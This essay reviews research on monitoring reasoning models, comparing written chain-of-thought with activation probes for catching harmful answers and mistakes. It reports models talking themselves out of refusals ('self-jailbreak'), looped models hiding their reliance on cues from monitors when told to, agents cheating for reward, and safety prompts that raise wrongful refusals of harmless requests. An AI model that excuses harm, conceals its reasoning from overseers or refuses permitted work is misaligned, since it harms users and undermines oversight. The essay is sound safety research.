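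### Recognising harm and answering anyway

Mao and colleagues studied chains of thought to find out why reasoning would make a model less safe. They divided each chain into three stages: noticing a risk, analysing it and deciding how to respond. They then used another model to check whether the first stage identified the harm.

In nearly 80% of the unsafe cases that Mao and colleagues analysed, the model identified the request as harmful but reversed that judgment later in its reasoning. They call this "self-jailbreak". In their example, a model identifies a question about building a bomb as dangerous, then reasons that the user might be a student. For DeepSeek-R1, 93.7% of unsafe answers followed this pattern.

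In more than half of the self-jailbreaks, the model reasoned that a warning would make the answer acceptable, then gave both. In another 37% to 41%, it invented an innocent purpose for the user, and in a few it was confused by the prompt's convoluted logic.

*SafeRBench* shows a similar split between recognising harm and acting on it. On questions about cybersecurity and privacy, models often identified the intent to attack but also gave the most usable answers to these questions. But across the 19 reasoning models that Gao and colleagues tested, those that recognised the user's intent more often strongly tended to give safer answers (the rank correlation between intent recognition and the answers' risk was −0.95). Both findings can be true, since safety training could teach a model both to look for bad intent and to refuse when it finds it.

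So the hopeful case is right that models often notice the harm. It assumes too much about what happens next.

### When the decision is made

The written argument may also have little effect on whether the model refuses or complies. Ri and colleagues studied the open reasoning models Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. They trained a linear probe on the activation of the first token in the reasoning section to predict whether the model would refuse or comply. Its AUROC ranged from 0.84 to 0.95 across the models. A classifier given only the text of that token did little better than chance. When they probed earlier positions, the signal was weak through most of the prompt and rose sharply near the end.

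The probe's success shows only that the early activation correlates with the outcome. The activation might predict the conclusion of the reasoning even if the model needs the reasoning to reach it. The probe might also partly detect which collection a prompt came from, since the harmful prompts came from two collections and the harmless ones from five. Ri and colleagues therefore ran three tests that changed the reasoning and measured the effect on the answer.

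In the first, they sampled eight chains of thought for each prompt and cut each one off after 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length. From each cut, they had the model produce eight final answers. If q is the share of those eight that are refusals, the disagreement among them is

4q(1 − q)

Disagreement is 0 if all eight answers agree, 0.44 if one differs from the rest, and 1 if they split evenly. Answers chosen by coin flips would average 0.875. The actual average was below 0.2 with only the first 20% of the reasoning, and it fell further with longer pieces. A short opening therefore nearly fixes the outcome. However, this measure doesn't detect changes from one cut to the next. All eight answers could comply after 20% of the reasoning and refuse after 60%, and disagreement would be 0 both times.

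The second test covers part of that gap. Ri and colleagues sampled 32 answers to each prompt with thinking and 32 without, and compared the majority decisions. The decision was the same for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and the type of prompt. Where decisions changed, no model improved on both harmful and harmless prompts. Thinking made three of the models more likely to comply with both types, and made GPT-OSS-20B more likely to refuse both.

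The third test looked at individual sentences. Other language models marked each sentence in the reasoning as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance, or neutral. Only 15% to 34% of the chains of thought ever changed sides. At each change, the researchers cut the reasoning just before and just after it, sampled 100 answers from each cut, and compared the refusal rates. Between 71% and 92% of the changes had no statistically significant effect. About three quarters occurred when at least 95% of the answers already went the same way, so the decision was nearly certain even though the reasoning changed sides.

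With 100 answers on each side, a shift from 50% to 60% would often not be statistically significant, so some changes that Ri and colleagues classify as ineffective may have had a small effect. The few changes with a significant effect nearly always moved the answer in the direction the text suggested. Deliberation about safety can therefore influence these models, but rarely does. Letting them think for longer than they naturally would made no difference.

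These results change how we should read self-jailbreak, in which a chain of thought recognises harm and then excuses it. In many cases, the model may have been going to comply from the start, and the excuse may not have caused the harmful answer. This is consistent with the higher rates of harmful answers with thinking on, because a rise of 2 to 11 points requires the outcome to change for only a minority of prompts. Some of those changes may even happen before the model writes any reasoning, because turning thinking on alters the end of the prompt, where the signal becomes strong.

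The last tokens of the reasoning may matter too. *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff* (Yin et al., 2025), which Ri and colleagues cite, found that many poorly aligned reasoning models keep a strong refusal signal through most of their thinking and lose it just before the answer. If this is common, a safety analysis immediately before the answer could work better than a reminder at the start.

### Reasoning directed at safety

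If undirected thinking does so little, an operator might instead force the model to reason about harm. Ri and colleagues tested several methods of this kind on harmful prompts and on harmless prompts that sound harmful. The table shows two that need no training. SafePath begins the reasoning with a short phrase about safety, and SafeRemind inserts safety reminders partway through. All figures are percentages, and lower is better.

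| Model | Harmful answered: no method | SafePath | SafeRemind | Harmless refused: no method | SafePath | SafeRemind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9 | 68.2 | 80.8 | 6.0 | 13.5 | 11.0 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6 | 30.7 | 32.5 | 21.2 | 49.1 | 44.9 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3 | 31.9 | 33.3 | 38.5 | 71.9 | 70.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5 | 22.5 | 21.3 | 44.9 | 48.8 | 49.2 |

On every model, both methods reduced harmful answers and increased wrongful refusals. Ri and colleagues conclude that the methods mainly push models towards refusing. This fits Phi-4-Reasoning best, where SafeRemind prevented harmful answers to 14% of harmful prompts but caused refusals of another 32% of harmless ones. The trade-off was better on Olmo, at 38% and 24%. On most models, the reasoning also became less deliberative and changed sides less often. We would expect this if the inserted phrase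 acts as the start of a refusal, which the model then completes.

The training method in *R1-ACT* performed poorly in the same tests. On Qwen3-8B it reduced compliance with harmful prompts from 86.9% to 57.0%, but raised refusals of harmless ones from 6.0% to 37.8%. It increased compliance with harmful prompts on the other three models, including from 26.5% to 54.6% on GPT-OSS-20B. In and colleagues developed the method on models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and training on a thousand short examples in that style may have displaced safety behaviour that the other models already had. The harmful prompts were also chosen to be difficult. The retest doesn't refute the original results, but an operator can't assume that such a method will work on another model.

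Mao and colleagues had more success by training models on corrected versions of their own reasoning. Their method finds where a chain of thought excuses the harm and rewrites the analysis and decision that follow, but keeps the original recognition of the risk. On Qwen3-32B, this reduced the average attack success rate across five tests from 39.8% to 6.1%, while accuracy in mathematics, science and programming fell by less than one point. The main comparison included no harmless requests that sound harmful, so these figures don't show how much of the reduction came from refusing more often.

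The evidence is therefore better for directed reasoning than for plain thinking, at least for reducing harmful answers. But if a forced-reasoning prompt mentions safety, a false alarm can make the model refuse a harmless request as well as delay the answer. In the earlier example, the probe flagged 19,980 harmless requests in a million, and the monitor wrongly blocked about 200. If a reminder raised refusals among those 19,980 requests by 5 percentage points, as SafeRemind did on Qwen3-8B, the model would refuse about 1,000 more. SafeRemind's increase was measured on prompts chosen because they sound harmful, but harmless requests that set off a probe probably often sound harmful too.

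### Frontier models and honest requests

The tests that compared answers with thinking on and off used only open models, most of them from the Qwen3 family. Their safety training may differ a great deal from that of a frontier model. Latif and colleagues cite OpenAI's deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers, as a case where reasoning improved safety. A model trained that way might respond to thinking differently from Qwen3. Latif and colleagues also tested three large commercial models, which gave harmful answers to only 2.5% to 5.5% of requests, but they did not compare those models' answers with thinking on and off.

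All these experiments also used requests that the model should either refuse or answer. The request to delete the old backups is different because the model has to work out what else would be lost with the folder, and reasoning usually helps with that kind of task. Ri and colleagues note that researchers find it much harder to read the final answer from early activations on difficult reasoning problems than on easy ones. Reasoning could therefore help more with high-stakes mistakes than with malicious requests, but none of these experiments tested that.

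### A trigger with nobody reading

Suppose a probe flags risky requests and the system switches on thinking, but no monitor checks the result. If the model behaves as Qwen3-32B did in Mao and colleagues' tests, 1,000 flagged harmful requests would lead to about 415 harmful answers, compared with 309 if thinking had stayed off. A probe that caught more harmful requests would therefore lead to more harmful answers.

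Reasoning could also make the answers more useful to an attacker. Gao and colleagues found that thinking made the largest Qwen3 model's answers easier to act on, and a working plan can do more damage than a vague reply. In the self-jailbreak cases, the chain of thought would often contain a plain statement that the request is harmful, but without a monitor, nothing would stop the answer.

Adding a monitor can reverse this increase, but with the Qwen3-32B figures it would have to block 106 of the 415 harmful answers, or about 26%, just to get back to the 309 produced without thinking. The equivalent share is about 14% for the 8B model and about 9% for the 14B model. A monitor that caught 80% would leave 83 harmful answers from Qwen3-32B. The same monitor might do equally well by reading the direct answers, in which case the forced reasoning would have added nothing.

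An operator can measure the effect on their own model before relying on it. They can take harmful and harmless requests that the probe flags, sample several answers to each with thinking on and off, and have people check the judge's decisions in both modes. If thinking increases harmful answers, the operator could still force it to give the monitor reasoning to check, but should hold back every answer to a flagged request until the monitor has checked it.

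## Does the written reasoning tell a monitor more than the probe already knew?

A monitor can sometimes learn details from written reasoning that a probe's score doesn't contain, such as which folder a command would delete and what else is in it, and can then check them. But in tests, probes on a model's activations often predict its behaviour better than people or language models reading the text. The text tends to be least informative on tasks the model could have done without writing anything, which are most of the tasks a trigger deals with.

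### What a score leaves out

In the example of the old backups, the probe returned 0.83 for high stakes. It would return about the same score whether the model was going to ask for confirmation or delete the only copy of last year's accounts, because the request is the same. A monitor reading the reasoning can tell these cases apart.

The written reasoning may contain information that the model had not yet worked out when the probe read the prompt. For example, the model might not yet have worked out that the folder also held the accounts, so no probe could have detected it at that point. A probe also estimates only the one thing it was trained on, so the text can report something that was already in the activations but that nobody had trained a probe to find. A monitor reading the text can notice a danger that its operator never thought of.

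A factual claim in the reasoning is useful even if it didn't influence the model's decision, because the monitor can check it. The monitor can check whether a second copy of the accounts exists, but not whether the model only wants to help the employee. A forced-reasoning prompt should therefore probably ask for facts, such as what the folder contains and when someone last opened each file, and for where those facts came from.

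Written reasoning also helps people investigate incidents. In Kahn's *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future …* (2026), a Fortune article, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network says that reading the agents' chains of thought was one of the only ways to reconstruct July's attack on Hugging Face. A log of probe scores might have shown when the agents' behaviour changed, but not what they were trying to do.

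### Reasoning compared with answers and actions

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) compares what monitors can learn from reasoning with what they can learn from behaviour. It defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour, and measures it with 13 evaluations in 24 environments. Some evaluations add something to the model's input, such as a hint, and test whether a monitor can tell why the answer changed. Others use problems with only a few valid solutions and test whether a monitor can identify the steps the model took. The rest test whether a monitor can predict a measurable property of the outcome, such as whether a coding agent cheated to get its reward.

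In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs. They also benefited more from extra time to think, which is encouraging for a loop that sends unclear cases to a stronger monitor. One clear exception was Scruples, which tests whether a monitor can detect reasoning about pleasing the user, and where monitorability was very low.

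These results show that reasoning gives a monitor information beyond the final answer, but OpenAI did not compare reasoning with activations. Some of the tests also favour reasoning by design, since a monitor can rarely tell from a final answer whether a hint caused it. Models that thought for longer were easier to monitor, so a monitor may learn less from a few hundred tokens of forced reasoning than from the long chains of thought in the evaluation.

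OpenAI also tried asking the model a follow-up question, such as "Did you do something sketchy?", with the original reasoning and answer still in its context. This generally made the model easier to monitor, especially at low reasoning effort, and asking repeatedly helped further. The monitor gained less when it saw only the reply and not the reasoning behind it, so that reasoning was more revealing than the reply.

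A trigger could use the same method by letting the model answer, withholding the answer and then asking the model about it. However, the results are preliminary, and the models had reasoned before answering. Such a question also reveals what the monitor is looking for, as Tillman and Mossing warned.

Another option is to send flagged requests to a smaller model that thinks for longer. OpenAI trained models across a hundredfold range of pretraining computation and found that a smaller model at higher reasoning effort could nearly match a larger one at low effort and was easier to monitor. The smaller model used more computation, and OpenAI did not account for the extra waiting time. It trained each model once and measured ability only on mathematics, science and coding, so an operator would need to check that the smaller model handles high-stakes requests well enough.

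### Necessary and decorative reasoning

The best case for reading the model's written reasoning is in the title of a July 2025 paper by Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. This is the necessity argument of Korbak and colleagues, and it doesn't cover reasoning that a system forces on an easy task. On such a task, the model may have already settled on its answer and then written something that only looks like deliberation.

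Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, measures in *Reasoning Theater* how often a model keeps deliberating in text although its activations already indicate the final answer. It calls such reasoning "performative", but the term doesn't imply that the model intends to deceive anyone.

In the study, Goodfire gave multiple-choice questions to DeepSeek-R1, GPT-OSS-120B and several smaller models. At points throughout the reasoning, Goodfire predicted the model's final answer in three ways: with an attention probe on the activations, by making the model answer immediately, and by having another language model read the text so far. Performativity is the gap in accuracy between the text reader and either of the other two methods.

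On MMLU, where many questions only require recalling a fact, the probe and the immediate answers were well above chance from the start, while the text reader lagged behind. On one history question, the probe predicted the answer with high confidence before the prompt had ended. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through the options several times. On GPQA-Diamond, whose harder science questions take several steps, all three methods started with low accuracy and improved together. Larger models settled on their MMLU answers earlier than smaller models, presumably because more of the questions were easy for them.

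Accuracy depended heavily on the type of probe. The best attention probe predicted the final answer on MMLU with 88% accuracy, averaged over all positions in the reasoning. A linear probe on a single token never exceeded 32%, compared with 25% for guessing.

Phrases such as "Wait" were twice as common in responses where the probe's confidence was low as in those where it was high. But an individual "Wait" didn't reliably coincide with a change in the probe's prediction, so a monitor shouldn't treat one as proof that the model has reconsidered.

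An operator could use this kind of probe to cut decorative reasoning short. Goodfire stopped DeepSeek-R1 once the probe's confidence reached 95%, which saved 68% of tokens on MMLU and 33% on GPQA-Diamond while keeping accuracy above 95% of its original level. At 50 tokens a second, a 68% saving would cut the user's wait for 600 tokens of forced reasoning from 12 seconds to about 4.

But an early exit could also remove useful text. A model may decide to delete a folder before it starts writing, and still list the folder's contents in its eighth sentence. The list would be decorative in Goodfire's sense, because it didn't affect the decision, but a monitor could use it to block the deletion.

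### Probes on the activations behind the text

*Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (2025) challenges the idea that reading the text is the best way to monitor reasoning. Chan, Yong and Bach gave harmful requests to five open reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, then tested which methods could predict from the reasoning whether the model would refuse. In one example, the model wrote that the task was illegal and that it should not respond, but then gave the harmful instructions.

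The probe was a logistic regression on the activation at the end of a sentence of reasoning. It competed against monitors that read the text, including GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-nano and o4-mini, as well as a smaller language model fine-tuned for the task, classifiers from the safety benchmarks, and seven computer-science graduate students.

In the comparison with people, every method had at most 100 training examples and 60 test cases. The probe did best. Students who had studied the training examples did worse than those who had not, and interviews showed that they had relied on irrelevant cues, such as the length of the reasoning. One said that studying all 100 examples properly would have taken 20 hours.

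The table shows results from the larger tests, in percent. F1 here measures how well a method identified refusals, the less common outcome. PR-AUC summarises the same ability across all thresholds. The text columns give the highest score of any text method in each test.

| Model | Requests | F1, probe | F1, best text method | PR-AUC, probe | PR-AUC, best text method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
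| s1.1-7B | StrongReject | 69.1 | 52.1 | 73.3 | 58.7 |
| s1.1-7B | SORRY-Bench | 71.1 | 52.0 | 78.8 | 58.2 |
| s1.1-7B | HarmBench | 73.7 | 65.0 | 82.9 | 73.3 |
| s1.1-14B | StrongReject | 54.8 | 46.8 | 58.6 | 58.4 |
| s1.1-32B | StrongReject | 75.1 | 66.6 | 83.1 | 76.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | StrongReject | 56.3 | 44.0 | 52.7 | 53.2 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | StrongReject | 58.0 | 52.4 | 54.2 | 61.1 |

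The probe has the best F1 in every row, but it doesn't lead in PR-AUC for s1.1-14B and the two R1 models. On those models, part of the F1 gap may come from badly placed thresholds. The safety benchmarks' classifiers were built to judge finished answers, and Chan and colleagues applied them to reasoning, where the best threshold may be quite different. The results for s1.1-7B and s1.1-32B are more convincing, because the probe is well ahead on both measures.

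Chan and colleagues conclude that the text is often unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't reflect what the model is going to do. They looked through thousands of examples and found them all in coherent English, so they rule out the explanation that the text was too hard to follow. However, these models had learned to reason from mathematics and science problems and had no further safety training. A model trained to reason about safety might write text that predicts its answer better.

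The test also measures refusal prediction, which the proposed loop doesn't need. The loop holds the answer until the monitor has read it, and the answer shows whether the model refused. Predicting a refusal in advance can save tokens, but it doesn't make the final check more accurate. To improve that check, the reasoning must provide information that the answer doesn't contain, and this study didn't measure whether it does.

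One of the paper's findings does support forced reasoning. On s1.1-7B, the probe's F1 was about 50 before the model had written any reasoning and rose steadily to between 75 and 80 by the end, so the activations became more informative as the model wrote. The increase may be somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers trained this probe on later points in the reasoning, which puts it at a disadvantage at the start. Still, forcing a model to reason might make a second probe measurement more accurate, even if nobody reads the text.

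### Following the score while the model writes

*Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues, 2026) studies how a probe's score changes from token to token, which it calls the score's trajectory. For example, if the harmfulness score is 0.9 at the end of the prompt and falls to 0.2 as the model reasons, the model will probably refuse. If the score stays near 0.9, the model is more likely to comply.

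The study covered seven open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. In 3% to 12% of cases, depending on the model and the requests, either the reasoning or the answer was harmful, but not both. Three language models read the reasoning and predicted whether the answer would be harmful. For each tested model, the best of the three had an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.88, compared with 0.90 to 0.95 for a probe that averaged the activations over the text.

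The probes had an advantage over the language models because only the probes had trained on data closely related to the test set. When Chrabąszcz and colleagues trained probes on the WildGuardMix dataset and tested them on another, Aegis, the AUROC fell to between 0.72 and 0.88 for five of the models. For the two Gemma models it fell to 0.31 and 0.46, which is worse than guessing.

Trajectories helped most in these bad cases. The researchers trained a second classifier on features of each trajectory, such as its trend, how much it fluctuates and where it ends up. Without any training on Aegis, this classifier raised the Gemma scores from 0.31 to 0.80 and from 0.46 to 0.84. In the 34 combinations of model and data where the ordinary probe scored below 0.70, the average gain was 0.217. For harmful answers, the most useful features described where the score settled.

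The last-token probe's score changed by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next, so a single reading was not very informative. Chrabąszcz and colleagues got stable trajectories by keeping the highest value so far for each number in the probe's internal representation.

A text reader most needs help when the text and the answer disagree. The ordinary probe and the trajectory classifier each caught only about 40% of these cases when the threshold allowed false alarms on 5% of harmless cases. Either is useful as an extra check, but used alone it would miss more than half of them.

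Predictions of harmful answers improved gradually as the model wrote more, as in Chan and colleagues' results, though in both studies the early signal was already well above chance. This gradual improvement and Ri and colleagues' finding that a short opening usually fixes whether a model refuses can both hold, because a decision can be nearly fixed before a probe can read it reliably.

### The same task with and without written reasoning

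Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, come closest to testing whether the written reasoning adds anything to a probe. They trained versions of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model that answer directly, write their reasoning first, or use latent reasoning. The latent reasoning models feed the activation from each step back in as the next input and write only the answer.

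The monitor had to detect whether the model had relied on a hint, in which the user suggested the correct answer to a question. The model counted as relying on the hint if it gave that answer with the hint but a different one without it. The monitor saw only the version with the hint, so it couldn't make this comparison.

The table gives the average AUROC on the datasets used for training. I calculated these averages from the scores on new datasets and the reported changes, so the last digit may be off by one. The text monitor is a fine-tuned language model. For the latent models, it reads a rough translation of the hidden steps into words.

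| How the model reasons | Arithmetic: text monitor | Arithmetic: probe | Common sense: text monitor | Common sense: probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not at all | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| In writing | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Latently (CODI) | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Latently (SIM-CoT) | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.78 |

On arithmetic, written reasoning helped the text monitor do as well as the probe. But a probe on the model that answered directly, without reasoning, did just as well. On common-sense questions, the reasoning did not help the text monitor, and the probe was clearly better in every version except SIM-CoT, where the two were about equal.

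The researchers had to train the models to rely on hints, and the separately trained versions did so at different rates. The rows therefore aren't perfectly comparable, and we shouldn't conclude from them that writing out the reasoning made the common-sense model harder to probe.

The results differ between the tasks because a model that relied on the hint in arithmetic often calculated one number and then gave another, while on common-sense questions a model can write plausible support for almost any answer. In arithmetic, the answer contradicted the last step of the reasoning in 79% of the cases where the model relied on the hint and 4% of the others. On common-sense questions, the figures were 26% and 7%. When Ferreira and colleagues replaced the reasoning in the hint-reliant common-sense cases with reasoning from unrelated questions, the text monitor's AUROC rose from 0.68 to 0.82.

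Written reasoning helps a monitor most when the monitor can compare the steps with the answer. For example, a model asked to delete a folder might list the files, say it will keep one, and then issue a command that would delete it. Advice about whether to trust a business partner is more like a common-sense question, where the steps are harder to compare with the answer.

### When the decisive step stays in the activations

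If a deployed model reasoned latently, switching on thinking would give the monitor nothing to read. The operator could translate the hidden steps, but Ferreira and colleagues got uneven results. The translations of arithmetic reasoning often contained numbers from the actual calculation, but on common-sense questions one translator produced the same uninformative pattern, beginning with "People", for every step.

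Looped models are a less extreme case. They write ordinary text, but pass each token through some or all of their layers several times. If a model has F layers that run once and L layers that run T times, its effective depth is

F + T × L

Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, an open model from ByteDance, has 48 layers and runs them four times, for an effective depth of 192. Running them eight times would give a depth of 384. A deeper model can carry out more consecutive steps before it has to write anything.

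Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, varied the number of loops in two Ouro models without changing their weights. They used eight tasks in which the prompt contained a cue, such as the user's guess at the answer, and tested whether a monitor could tell from the reasoning that the model had used it. Their score divides how often the monitor detects this by how often it should:

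score = share of correct answers that the monitor attributes to the cue / minimum share that the cue caused

Suppose a model answers correctly 80% of the time with the cue and 20% without it. The cue then caused at least 60 of every 80 correct answers, or 75%. If the monitor attributes 45% of the correct answers to the cue, the score is 0.45/0.75, or 60%. Scores above 100% count as 100%.

When the prompt told the smaller Ouro model to hide its use of the cue, increasing the loops from four to eight lowered the score from 77.9% to 41.8% on logic, from 40.8% to 23.6% on science and from 54.4% to 43.6% on engineering. The other five tasks showed no consistent decline. Neither shorter reasoning nor lower accuracy explained the drop. In one logic puzzle, the larger model wrote at four loops that it was working towards the user's guess. At six loops it mentioned the guess only as a check, and at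 eight it gave the same answer without mentioning the guess.

The largest declines came when the model was told to hide something and ran twice its usual number of loops, so ordinary use may be less affected. Wang and colleagues also compared Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs its 22 layers twice, with six ordinary models of similar size or depth. Nanbeige4.2-3B averaged 78.8% under the same instruction to conceal, and the others scored between 66.2% and 79.3%. A looped design doesn't necessarily make a model harder to monitor, though these models differ in many other ways.

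If a model's loop count can be changed, an operator could run flagged requests with fewer loops, so that the model has to put more of its reasoning into text. Nobody seems to have tested this as a safety measure. It also has a limit, because at two loops the Ouro models repeated themselves so much on some tasks that Wang and colleagues left that setting out.

### Recurrent depth in GPT-6 Astra

Looping, also called recurrent depth, became controversial in September 2026, when The Information reported that OpenAI had used it in GPT-6 Astra. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, the report compared the design to an earlier research model by Geiping and colleagues, which repeats only some of its middle layers. Kahn reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looping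 to keep Astra's reasoning legible.

Raschka points out that reusing layers doesn't by itself suppress the chain of thought. It adds hidden computation before each token, just as ordinary layers do, so Kahn's description of looped models as writing only a final answer in natural language isn't true of looping in general. A model that does more computation per token may need to write fewer reasoning tokens, but so may a larger ordinary model.

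Several critics Kahn interviewed or quotes worried less about Astra than about the precedent. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that other companies might go further even if OpenAI doesn't, and called for an industry standard on monitorability. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a measure that such a standard could use. It approximates how much consecutive reasoning a model can do without writing any of it down.

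The Stack reports that the UK AI Security Institute has confirmed OpenAI's finding that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. The cause is disputed. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* reports that Tomek Korbak, now an alignment researcher at OpenAI, attributes the decline to models becoming more intelligent rather than to changes in architecture. Wang and colleagues' results can't settle the dispute, because the Ouro models are far smaller than Astra and nobody outside OpenAI knows how many loops Astra uses.

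Under both explanations, as a model becomes able to do more tasks without writing out its reasoning, the reasoning a trigger forces it to write is more likely to have no effect on its answer. If looping were the cause, an operator could avoid this by choosing a model without looping, but if the cause is general ability, every stronger model will have the same problem.

### Combining the text and the activations

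After the trigger, an operator who relies only on the written reasoning doesn't need access to activations, and gets reasons and facts that a person can check. Relying on text alone is weakest when the task is easy for the model or when the model has a reason to hide something.

Relying on activations alone avoids the delay of forced reasoning. On Ferreira and colleagues' tasks, this would have worked about as well as reading the text, or better. But the operator would get only a score, such as 0.83, with no explanation, and a reviewer would have to investigate the case from the beginning to tell a false alarm from a real danger. Probes can also fail badly on unfamiliar data.

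The third design runs a second probe while the model writes the forced reasoning. This takes almost no extra computation, and the operator can treat disagreement between the probe and the text monitor as a warning. In the earlier example, the trigger flags 900 dangerous requests and 19,980 harmless ones. Suppose the text monitor catches 80% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, the second probe catches 70% and wrongly flags 5%, and their errors are independent.

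| Text monitor | Second probe | Dangerous | Harmless | Share dangerous |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flags | Flags | 504 | 10 | 98% |
| Flags | Passes | 216 | 190 | 53% |
| Passes | Flags | 126 | 989 | 11% |
| Passes | Passes | 54 | 18,791 | 0.3% |

With the text monitor alone, the system would release 180 dangerous answers. If a stronger monitor investigated the 1,115 cases in the third row and recognised every dangerous one, the system would release 54. The stronger monitor would investigate about nine cases for each dangerous answer it stopped, which seems reasonable when the harms are serious.

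If the second probe repeated the first measurement, it would flag most of the 19,980 harmless requests again. It needs to measure something that can change as the model reasons, such as whether the model is going to comply.

The probe and the written reasoning can also disagree when nothing is wrong. The reasoning may raise a harm probe's score just by mentioning a danger, and on an easy question the activations may indicate the answer long before the text does. The operator would have to measure how often the two disagree on harmless requests before deciding which disagreements to investigate.

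This design is better suited to harmful requests than to honest mistakes. If the model has wrongly concluded that a folder contains nothing important, a probe for harm or deception has nothing to detect. A probe for errors might react, but Chrabąszcz and colleagues' ordinary probes for wrong answers had an AUROC of only 0.66 to 0.76 on MATH, a set of competition problems. The monitor's best chance of catching such a mistake is to find the claim about the folder in the written reasoning and check whether it is true.
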